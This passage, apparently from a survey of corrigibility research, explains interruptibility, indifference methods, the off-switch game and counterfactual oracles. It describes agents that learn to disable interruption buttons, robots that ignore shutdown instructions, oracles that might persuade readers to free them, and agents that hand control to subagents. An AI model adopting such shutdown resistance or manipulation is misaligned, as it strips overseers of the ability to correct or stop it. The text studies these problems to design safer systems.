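The formulas of 2010 to 2015 apply to an agent whose makers can read and edit its utility function, but many learning systems have no such function to edit. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong worked out in *Safely Interruptible Agents* what indifference would mean for an agent that learns by trial and error. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference and was covered by newspapers, which wrote about a "big red button" for dangerous AI.

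In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

### Interruptions as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator has to shut it down and carry it in. If each job counts once, these interruptions cut the average reward for an outdoor trip from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operators only wanted to keep it dry and still prefer the outdoor job.

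Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience doesn't solve the problem because, as Orseau and Armstrong note, it is likely to introduce its own bias. If operators interrupt mostly when a job is going badly, the remaining trips make that job look better than it is. This is the same distortion that rewarded agents for managing the news.

Their solution was to make the interruption act on the agent's choices and leave the environment alone. An interruption scheme has three parts:

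- a rule, I, that looks at the history so far and determines whether to interrupt, for example because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is at the edge of a cliff;
- a substitute policy, such as stepping back from the edge;
- a probability, θ, that the interruption takes effect.

When an interruption takes effect, the agent follows the substitute policy instead of its own. The learning algorithm treats this switch as the agent's own decision.

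The probability θ resembles the random event in Armstrong's earlier designs, since a press of the button sometimes fails. Here, though, the failures are meant to let the agent learn where its own choices lead, which it could never do in a situation where the operators always interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong let θ rise towards 1, so the button becomes more reliable as the agent learns.

### What safe interruptibility means

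A learning agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that is best without interruptions, even though operators sometimes interrupt it. The formal definition compares the reward that the agent's own policy would collect if, after a history with interruptions, they stopped for good with the reward that the best possible policy would collect from the same point. For every interruption rule and every substitute policy, there must be some schedule of θ rising to 1 under which the gap between these rewards vanishes over time. In the strong form the gap itself shrinks to zero, and in the weak form its average over time does.

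The agent therefore ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, just as the agent in the corrigibility paper acts as if nobody will press the button. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that the policy that collects the most reward given the interruptions, which in the rain example is the one that stays out of the rain, does not generally meet the definition.

### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa does not

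Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target. Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′).
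- Sarsa's target is r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action that the agent in fact takes.

Q-learning is an "off-policy" method, meaning that it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa, which is "on-policy", learns the value of the behaviour that occurs, including any behaviour that the operators impose.

Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample for Sarsa has two states, which can be pictured as two rooms, and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first room, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or go to the second room for a reward of 1. In the second room, working gives a reward of 1 and idling gives 0. Suppose that both actions lead back to the first room, and that half the time the operators interrupt the agent in the second room by making it idle. Without interruptions, the best policy is to go and then work, which has a discounted return of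 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

| Action in the first room | Q-learning's estimate | Sarsa's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7 |
| Stay | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 |

Sarsa values the second room at 1.4, the average of its estimates of 1.9 for working and 0.9 for idling, since each happens half the time. The Sarsa agent therefore stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Even if the operators then stopped interrupting, its policy would still collect 1.8 when 2 was available, and this gap would never close. In Q-learning, the imposed idling lowers only the estimate for idling, so the agent still goes to the second room to work.

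Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa is also safely interruptible with one small change. The modified version, which they called Safe-Sarsa, computes its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operators make the agent do something else.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs require bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which interruptions make harder. In one schedule that works, the agent explores at random on its nth visit to a state with probability c/√n, and an interruption there fails with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent explores and the interruption fails is then cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps trying every action. However, this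 means the button sometimes doesn't work. With c′ = 1, it has a one in ten chance of failing on the agent's hundredth visit to the cliff edge. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows learning.

The method also requires states that include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals, as Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation*.

Few real environments are this simple, so Orseau and Armstrong also considered an ideal agent that no computer could run, in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had defined such an agent in 2011. It goes through a list of possible environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has observed, and occasionally acts at random for a while. Orseau and Armstrong made the random periods more frequent and proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in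 the weak form. An interruption at step t fails with probability 1/log(t + 1), or about 7% after a million steps. The original agent would have needed a failure rate of about 38% at the same step.

In environments where an agent can make irreversible mistakes, the definition of safe interruptibility compares it with an optimal agent that starts from the same history. An agent that caused lasting damage while exploring can therefore still count as safely interruptible.

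### What the result leaves open

Orseau and Armstrong presented the ideal agent as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's worry that a very capable agent would resist shutdown. The ideal agent can plan far ahead and still ignore interruptions, but it ignores them because its models of the world leave them out and treat its future actions as always its own. An agent that knew about the circuit that replaces its choices and how to cut the wire could compare futures with and without the circuit. The calculation that favours disabling an off switch, 9 against 7, would then apply again.

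The result removes a bias in learning but does not solve the planning problem. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) similarly describes the topic as the part of corrigibility seen from the perspective of machine learning, where an agent that people interrupt must not learn to avoid future interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the operators had written a correct reward function for the task, but a shutdown button is meant to help even when the reward function is wrong. Their approach also didn't handle scheduled interruptions well. If operators stop a robot at 2 a.m. every night, it should put its work in order beforehand, but a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

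### The Gridworlds test

DeepMind researchers tested the theory in November 2017. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid environments, each at most ten cells by ten, to illustrate eight safety problems, the first of which was safe interruptibility.

AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) includes a test of whether an agent learns to avoid interruption. The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for every step in an episode of up to 100 steps. Its route passes through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, stepping on that tile holds the agent there until the episode ends, and it keeps losing 1 point per step. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button elsewhere on the grid, and it collects the most reward by making this detour. The intended behavior is to go straight to the goal. The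 paper measures this with a score hidden from the agent, which counts reward only in episodes without an interruption.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) trained two algorithms for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press a button that disabled the interruptions. Rainbow, an off-policy method related to Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted. The test was simple, and pressing the button changed A2C's plotted scores by only 4 points.

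Rainbow's result also depended on which move the program recorded. When an interruption replaced the agent's move, the program had to record the move that actually happened (up) instead of the one the agent had proposed (left), which required a small change to the code. Had Rainbow recorded "left", it would have learned that choosing left on that tile leaves it in place, and it would again have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

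Leike and colleagues cautioned that their hidden score only approximates safe interruptibility. The score can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, and it could introduce a bias if used to train an agent.

Another of their environments shows the same off-policy property doing harm, because a learner that ignores how operators change its actions also ignores how it has changed them itself. A gold coin is worth 50, and on the way lies a flask of whisky worth 5. An agent that drinks the whisky then moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank it because it valued the state after drinking as if it could still follow the best policy and walk straight to the gold, which it could no longer do reliably. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the flask.

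#### Later results

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed another way to hide interruptions from the agent. Pressing the button moves the agent into a simulated copy of its world, where it keeps collecting reward while the operators control the real machine. In a small gridworld, an agent with an ordinary button learned to take a detour to disable it and earned a reward of 9,945. When the button moved the agent into a simulation instead, the agent earned the maximum of 9,967. The method requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the real world. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the interruption problem to several agents learning at the same time.

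Later work blurred the division between on-policy and off-policy methods. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) generalised Orseau and Armstrong's framework to cover many ways of altering an agent's actions. One on-policy version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, but another version does not, and neither do evolution strategies, which are also on-policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the version of Sarsa that learns from the altered action as trying to disable the off switch. Whether an agent adapts to interruptions therefore depends on which action its update rule uses.

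Hudson built a gridworld modelled on the DeepMind test and found that standard training methods still produced agents that resisted correction.

### The off-switch game

Also in 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a rival approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. They suggested that an agent should want its operators to be able to switch it off, because it can learn something about its goal from their decision. The team included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

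In the game, a robot that aims to benefit a human is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the human, U. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10, and that the human knows which.

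| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best, since the human stops the robot only when stopping it is an improvement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. Here it is 7 − 4 = 3. Their first theorem states that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

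This robot would give up any amount of utility below 3 to keep its button working, whereas an indifferent agent would not give up even 0.01. The robot has this incentive only if a press carries information about the value of its action. If lightning tripped the switch instead of the human, with the same probability but regardless of the action's value, the robot would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

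#### When the robot stops deferring

The robot has to allow for human mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 3 in the example, which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.7. The robot in this example therefore defers only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot's own best guess. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, the human would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

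For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the second theorem gives the general condition. The robot defers if

σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain and the human has good judgement, and less reason when it already has a strong opinion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that robots should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's choice for any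 belief and any pattern of human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recast the problem as a different kind of game.

#### The objection from a wrong model

The theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's goals are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with MIRI's support, examines what happens when they are not. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. There is a 1 in 10 chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which would make the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The robot is uncertain about the human's preferences but certain of the faulty formula, so it takes the risky action and ignores an instruction to shut down. This happens in 5% of games, and the loss averages 2.5 over all games, more than the human can gain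 from the other 95%.

Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown instruction restores a positive result, but only until the robot finds a way to avoid the place where it would receive the instruction. Carey then tried utility indifference, assigning shutdown a value equal to whatever the robot expected to gain once it had reached the button. This worked if the detour slightly reduced the robot's expected utility and failed if it slightly increased it, for instance because the robot could reuse the button's parts. Theorem 6 of the corrigibility paper describes the same weakness. Making the robot exactly indifferent between the two routes left its choice undefined.

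MIRI's better-known version of the objection is the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers in order to learn has less reason to defer as it learns more, and if it can learn by watching people, it may prefer to avoid shutdown, finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of this problem, remarking that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that means to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure of the colour, so it accepts advice about that, but not about whether to make paperclips.

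This is harmless if the robot's starting beliefs allow for the truth, because a robot that has learned everything would then know what people want. It matters when the designers have left the truth out of those beliefs, as in Carey's case. Carey concluded that designers should look for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module.

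## 2017: Armstrong and O'Rourke's classification of indifference methods

By 2017, researchers had applied indifference to explosives, oracles, changes of goal, shutdown buttons and interruptions, with a different formula for each. Armstrong wrote a paper that sorted these methods by what they achieve. It appeared in December 2017, and he revised it in 2018 with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. Some earlier papers had combined several methods, which made it hard to tell what each part did. Armstrong and O'Rourke separated three goals:

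- Event-dependent rewards make an agent's reward depend on an event, such as a button press, without giving the agent a reason to change the event's probability.
- Effective disbelief makes an agent behave as if an event would never happen.
- Seamless transition makes an agent change from one reward function to another without seeking or resisting the change beforehand.

Each method applies a simple operation to a reward function that the agent's designers need not fully understand. The indifference is meant to last no matter how capable the agent becomes.

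### A partly observed world

The paper's agent never sees the full state of its world. On each turn it receives an observation, which gives some evidence about the state, and then takes an action. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The interaction ends after a fixed number of turns. A history, h, is the sequence of observations and actions so far.

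In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the current state and action. Armstrong and O'Rourke use reward functions that assign a number to a whole history, because some of the methods reward an agent based on events several turns earlier. They assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. If its estimates are wrong, its makers have to calculate every correction from those estimates, since the agent plans with them.

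Each event X has an indicator, I_X, which is 1 if a complete history shows that X happened, 0 if it shows that X didn't, and a probability if the history leaves the matter open. Partway through, the expected value of the indicator can depend on the agent's policy, π:

I_X(h, π) = Σ I_X(h_n) × μ(h_n | h, π)

The sum covers every complete history h_n that could follow from h, and μ is the probability of each. An event is unriggable if this value is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far, and riggable otherwise. For most agents, tomorrow's weather is unriggable. An operator's decision to press a button is riggable if the agent can alarm the operator or lock the door.

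### The wristband robot

The paper's main example is a robot that serves drinks to adults at an event. Half of the attendees are adults, and a person's appearance correctly suggests whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot first gives the attendee a wristband, withholds one, or asks for ID, which carries a penalty of 1. In 1 case in 100, a human then checks the attendee's ID. If the robot has made a mistake, the human corrects the wristband and penalizes the robot by 1. Finally, the robot decides whether to serve a drink. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

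Each half of this reward works on its own. A robot that cares only about the fines and the cost of asking gives wristbands to people who look like adults, and one that cares only about the drinks serves people who have wristbands.

The two together fail. Suppose the attendee looks under age, and so has a 1 in 3 chance of being an adult.

- If the robot hands out a wristband, a human catches the mistake in 2/3 × 1/100 = 2/300 of cases. The robot then pays the fine and serves nothing. In the other 298/300, it serves a drink and gains 1. The total is 298/300 − 2/300, or about 0.987.
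- If the robot withholds the wristband, it usually serves nothing and gets 0. In 1/300 of cases, a human finds that the attendee is an adult, and the robot pays 1 in fines but gains 1 from the drink. The total is 0.
- If the robot asks for ID, it loses 1 and gains 1 a third of the time, which comes to about −0.667.

So the robot gives everyone a wristband and serves everyone who still has it. This earns an average of 0.99 per attendee, whereas giving wristbands only to those who look like adults would earn about 0.497. The organisers meant the wristband to inform the robot's second decision, but the robot decides who gets one and has a reason to give one to everyone.

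### Event-dependent rewards

If an event is unriggable, its makers can use a compound reward, which weights two reward functions by the probability of the event:

R = I_X × R₁ + (1 − I_X) × R₀

The agent pursues R₁ more as X becomes more likely, and it can't expect to shift the weights through its actions. But the wristband is riggable, so the robot has a reason to hand out wristbands under this formula. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two ways to replace a riggable event with unriggable ones.

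#### The policy counterfactual

The policy counterfactual replaces the question "does this person have a wristband?" with "would this person have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID?" The makers choose a default policy, π₀, and define a new event, Y, as X happening under that policy:

I_Y(h) = Σ_s μ(s₀ = s | h) × I_X(π₀, s)

Here s₀ is the world's initial state, and I_X(π₀, s) is the probability that X would have happened if the agent had followed the default policy π₀ from state s. Theorem 7 states that Y is unriggable. The agent can learn more about s₀ but cannot change it, and the second factor refers only to the default policy.

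In the example, I_Y is the probability that the attendee is an adult. If the attendee looks under age, a drink is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot doesn't serve one, with or without a wristband. The wristband then affects only the risk of a fine, which is twice as high if the robot hands one out.

The method needs a default policy under which the agent can learn from the event what its makers want it to know. The paper suggests either a policy devoted entirely to learning or a policy of doing nothing. With the second, the agent pursues whatever goal people would have chosen had it been inactive. The main limitation is that people lose actual control over the agent. Suppose the organisers took the wristband off an adult who had already drunk too much. The robot would still serve that person, because someone who had shown ID at the start would have had a wristband.

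#### The causal counterfactual

Under the causal counterfactual, the actual wristband still determines what the robot does. Like Taylor's three-sided die, the method relies on a rare chance event, in this case a human check. Let Y₀ be the event that a human checks and the attendee is an adult, and Y₁ the event that a human checks and the attendee is under age. The robot's reward for serving a drink is now 1 in Y₀, −1 in Y₁ and 0 if nobody checks.

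In the cases that count, the robot can't affect who ends up with a wristband, because the human corrects every mistake. Giving one to someone who looks under age is worth 1/300 from drinks, from the cases where a check confirms the person is an adult, minus 2/300 in expected fines.

| What determines the value of a drink | Hand out a wristband | Withhold it | Ask for ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual wristband | 0.987 | 0 | −0.667 |
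| The policy counterfactual | −0.007 | 0 | −0.667 |
| The causal counterfactual | −0.003 | 0 | −0.997 |

The robot still obeys the wristband when deciding whether to serve a drink. If it sees one, it can rule out Y₁, because a check would have removed the wristband from someone under age. It can't rule out Y₀, because a check that finds no mistake leaves no trace. Serving the drink therefore has a small positive value, and the robot serves it. Without a wristband, the value is negative. Theorem 11 proves the general result that an agent that is certain that X has happened, whatever it does next, acts as if it maximised R₁, and an agent that is certain X hasn't happened maximises R₀.

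The proof depends on four conditions:

- The agent cannot influence the probability of Y₀ or Y₁.
- Y₁ happens only if X does, and Y₀ only if X does not.
- Each of the two is statistically independent of the reward function attached to it.
- The agent can never rule out both.

For a shutdown button, the design works like Taylor's die but uses quantum events instead of a roll. The paper describes "one slight flaw" in the design. If the human wants to press the button, the agent knows that a press is likely, but it still devotes half of its efforts to preparing for the possibility that something blocks the press.

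#### Correcting for the agent's own influence

Armstrong also proposed a method that the classification omits. In *The best value indifference method (so far)*, he objected that earlier methods did not distinguish between an agent learning that people intend to press a button and an agent persuading them to press it. His alternative lets the agent learn but subtracts the effect of its own influence.

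Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two reward functions and can ask its operator a leading question. The answer will raise the probability of the first function to 0.9 with probability 2/3, and to 0.6 otherwise. The average is 0.8, which is 0.3 higher than before the question. The agent therefore subtracts 0.3 from the probability it reaches after the answer, leaving 0.6 or 0.3, which average 0.5. If the subtraction would produce a probability below 0 or above 1, the agent uses the nearest valid values that keep the average at its original value.

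This agent makes accurate bets and can't gain by linking a button to a lottery. However, it no longer follows people's answers exactly. In the example, it acts on 0.6 when the answer supports 0.9. Armstrong acknowledged that such differences would accumulate, but thought they would usually discourage the agent from influencing people, since it would tend to get more reward when people agreed with its reward function.

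### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke introduce effective disbelief with a coin. An agent that believes heads to be impossible will bet any amount on tails at any odds. So will an agent that knows heads is possible but whose gains and losses don't count if the coin lands heads. To make an agent with reward R behave as if X will never happen, its makers give it the reward

R′ = I_X × c + (1 − I_X) × R

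where c is any constant. Theorem 13 requires X to be unriggable. The agent then can't affect how often it receives c, so the size of c doesn't matter. If the agent could influence X, it would prevent X when c was too low and cause it when c was too high, as with the fixed payment for shutting down.

The formula also gives the right behaviour when the agent has only partial evidence. Suppose a witness who is right 9 times in 10 has seen the coin and will announce the result. The two announcements are equally likely. The agent counts its reward at 0.9 of its value after hearing "tails" and at 0.1 after hearing "heads". It therefore plans as if the witness will say "tails" 9 times in 10, as someone who thought heads impossible would expect.

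Effective disbelief also fixes the wristband robot, without changing the event that the drinks depend on. The makers multiply the robot's whole original reward by (1 − I_Z), where Z is the event that nobody checks the attendee's ID. The robot then acts as if a human will check every time. Under that assumption, giving a wristband to someone who looks under age is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, asking for ID is worth −2/3, and withholding the wristband is worth 0.

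The robot's disregard for 99 cases in 100 is both the method's strength and its weakness. The definition directly implies that the robot would accept any loss in those cases for the slightest gain in the remaining one. Fallenstein's agent made this bad bet with the businessperson.

### Oracles whose answers may be erased

Effective disbelief is well suited to prediction, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that an oracle had unlimited intelligence, that at least one of its possible answers would lead a reader to release the oracle, and that release would give it the highest possible reward.

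Their counterfactual oracle answers a question about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle gets 0, its makers shut it down, and only then does anyone read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

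where o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best average score comes from giving the expected value of F. An example is −(F − o)². Since only erased answers earn anything, the best answer is E[F | E], the value that the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer. This is the formula for effective disbelief with c = 0 and "someone reads the answer" as the event. An answer that persuades a reader to release the oracle now earns nothing.

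Armstrong's 2015 oracle needed a compensation for the cases where people read its answer. In the 2017 paper, the reward in those cases is a constant, so nobody has to calculate a compensation.

#### Forecasts that change the outcome

To show the drawback, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw a forecast, company 1 would make 25, company 2 would make 24, and so on down to 0 for company 26. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast.

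If a company would have made 6 had no one read a forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Once people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts would score best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make it true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. If each company came up equally often, the average squared error on published answers would level off at about 19.

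Whether this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them. For that purpose, the useful forecast is of what would happen if nobody were warned.

#### What the design requires

The oracle is only as good as its scoring in the erased cases. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. The scoring system also has to resist manipulation, and the paper assumes it does. The oracle learns only in erased cases, so making them rarer slows training.

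The method requires that people not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The same problem would arise if several companies ran their own counterfactual oracles and erased answers at different times, because each oracle would learn from a world that the others' published forecasts had influenced.

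The method can also work without a reward. A program that only predicts the next item in a sequence can use it if an erasure message sometimes appears in the sequence and the program always predicts as if one had just appeared.

The same paper describes a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which does not use effective disbelief. It can choose only from a short list of answers that its makers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no", and it gets its reward after people read the answer. It can therefore handle goals that people recognise only when they see them, but it can also make a forecast come true by announcing it. Its makers can't safely split a long answer between two such oracles and score them together, because each could supply half of a dangerous message.

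### Seamless transition

The third goal is for an agent to maximise R until some time t, as if it would maximise R forever, and then maximise a different reward function, R′. Simply rewarding it according to R before t and R′ afterwards doesn't achieve this.

Suppose the workshop robot knows that it will switch from chairs to tables at noon. If it spends the whole morning on chairs, it will build five chairs and four tables, for a reward of 9. If it spends some of the morning cutting table legs, it will build one chair fewer but two more tables, for a reward of 4 + 6 = 10. It therefore cuts the legs, which a robot that expected to build chairs all day would not do.

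Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, had noticed that a single quantity could express all the indifference results he knew of. To stop an agent from resisting or causing a change from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁, its makers pay it the difference between the two expected values, V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁), as the agent itself estimates them. In the classification, the agent receives this corrective reward immediately after the change:

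C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h)

V*(R, h) is the most R the agent could still expect after history h, and V(R′, π_A, h) is the R′ it expects under its own policy, π_A. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the result a pseudo-reward because it depends on the agent's policy and estimates as well as on what has happened.

If the workshop robot builds only chairs in the morning, by noon it has built five and could still build five more or four tables, so C = 5 − 4 = 1 and the day is worth 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. If it also cuts table legs, by noon it has built four chairs and could still build five more or six tables, so C = 5 − 6 = −1 and the day is worth 4 + 6 − 1 = 9. It therefore builds only chairs in the morning.

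Theorem 17 states that the agent acts optimally for R until t and for R′ from then on. The first part holds because the agent's expected value from just after the change is V(R′, π_A) + V*(R) − V(R′, π_A) = V*(R), which does not depend on R′. The second part holds because the agent has already received C and can no longer affect it.

#### The same correction for interrupted learners

An interruption changes a learning agent's policy but not its reward function. For Q-learning, which is off-policy, the correction is therefore zero, and this explains why Q-learning is already safely interruptible. For Sarsa, the correction is

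C = α × γ × [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves an estimate, and γ is the discount. The agent would have chosen action a in the next state, s′, but the operators made it take a′. In the example with two rooms, working is worth 1 more than idling and γ is 0.5, so each time the operators make the agent idle, the correction adds 0.5 × α. Sarsa with this correction is the algorithm that Orseau and Armstrong called Safe-Sarsa.

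#### Stability

The cancellation that makes the transition seamless also leaves the agent with no incentive to promote R′. In an earlier version of the paper, under his name alone, Armstrong noted that the agent would accept a plan to delete itself and hand control to a subagent that permanently maximised R. Carey had found a similar fault in 2017 with his own simple form of indifference, which gave an AI system no reason to preserve its shutdown button in subagents.

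The earlier version tried to fix this by subtracting slightly less:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) × V(R′, π_A, h)

With a small positive ε, the agent still cares slightly about how well it will do at R′. In the building-site example, ignoring the button gains 0.01 under U_N and loses 1,001 under U_S, so any ε above about 0.00001 makes the agent write the obedient software.

However, no fixed ε works for every pair of reward functions. In Armstrong's counterexample, an agent first chooses between action a, which earns ε/2 under R, and action b, which earns 1 under R′ after the change. The agent values b at ε × 1, which is more than ε/2, so it chooses b, although a maximiser of R would choose a. An agent that comes closer to a perfect transition also has less reason to protect the mechanism that will change its goal. The revised paper returned to the correction without ε.

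### Where the earlier proposals belong

| Proposal | Goal | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's explosives (2010) | Effective disbelief | The AI acts as if the explosives will fail |
| Armstrong's compensated change of values (2015) | Seamless transition | A rare blocked signal supplies the comparison |
| Taylor's three-sided die | Event-dependent rewards | Causal counterfactual |
| Safe interruptibility (2016) | Seamless transition | The policy changes and the reward stays the same |

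Some of these proposals combine methods. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a value learning proposal that Armstrong posted online as a combination of the causal counterfactual and seamless transition. The random signal in Armstrong's 2015 design also serves both functions.

The corrigibility paper's formula was meant to achieve both event-dependent rewards and seamless transition, but it depended directly on the button press, which the agent could rig. A footnote in the classification credits Fallenstein with finding the problems with making a reward depend on a riggable event. The correction in Theorem 17 avoids managing the news because it uses the reward the agent could still have received after the history that actually occurred. Readers of the corrigibility paper had suggested the same fix.

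### Objections that remained

The classification doesn't resolve Taylor's objections to causal counterfactuals, which Armstrong had already accepted in *The best value indifference method (so far)*. It also doesn't make seamless transition stable. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later work would go beyond indifference to agents that actively help people correct them.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) described a further problem with unriggable events. In its example, an agent will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets one if the other side wins instead. Whatever it chooses, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a win by white, so the event is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier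 than winning one, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover it but not change it. The policy counterfactual is uninfluenceable because it depends only on how the world began, but a compound reward built on an arbitrary unriggable event may not be.

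The 2017 formulas also cover only one agent. In *Indifference* (2019), Armstrong gave the example of two self-driving cars that race each other on a cold track to prepare for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Each car is then indifferent to being braked but gains when its rival is braked, so it learns to force its rival onto the ice.

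Armstrong's solution, which he developed with Henrik Åslund, compensates every agent whenever any agent's reward function changes. Suppose the second car has a 40% chance of winning and can make its win certain by forcing the first car onto the ice. If it does, the formula deducts the 0.6 it gains. The first car loses its 60% chance of winning and receives 0.6, so neither car gains or loses overall. The formula also covers reward functions that change at every step.

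David Manheim, commenting on the proposal, objected that the designers would need to know a great deal about all the agents to calculate these rewards, and that an agent that joined later could break the others' indifference. He also doubted that the rewards could be computed stably, because each agent's best policy might change with the reward the designers were trying to calculate.

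## 2019 to 2023: Safety layers, counterfactual planning and causal diagrams

Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction for a seamless transition between goals works only if the agent still has the correction when its goal changes. Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in the Netherlands, examined this condition in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). He then reformulated indifference as planning in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. Meanwhile, other researchers used causal diagrams of agents to work out what indifference does and does not achieve.

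### An agent that can rewrite its own goal

Researchers usually model a reward function as something outside the world that nothing can alter, so an agent in such a model has no reason to protect its goal. Holtman argued that Soares and colleagues had used a model of this kind, and that this partly explained why their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

In Holtman's model, the state of the world consists of the reward function stored in the agent's computer and everything else, written x. The agent acts on whichever reward function the computer holds. When it considers replacing its function r with another function s, it predicts what an agent with s would do and scores the outcome by r. V(r; s, x) is the total reward, measured by r, that follows if the computer holds s and the rest of the world is in state x.

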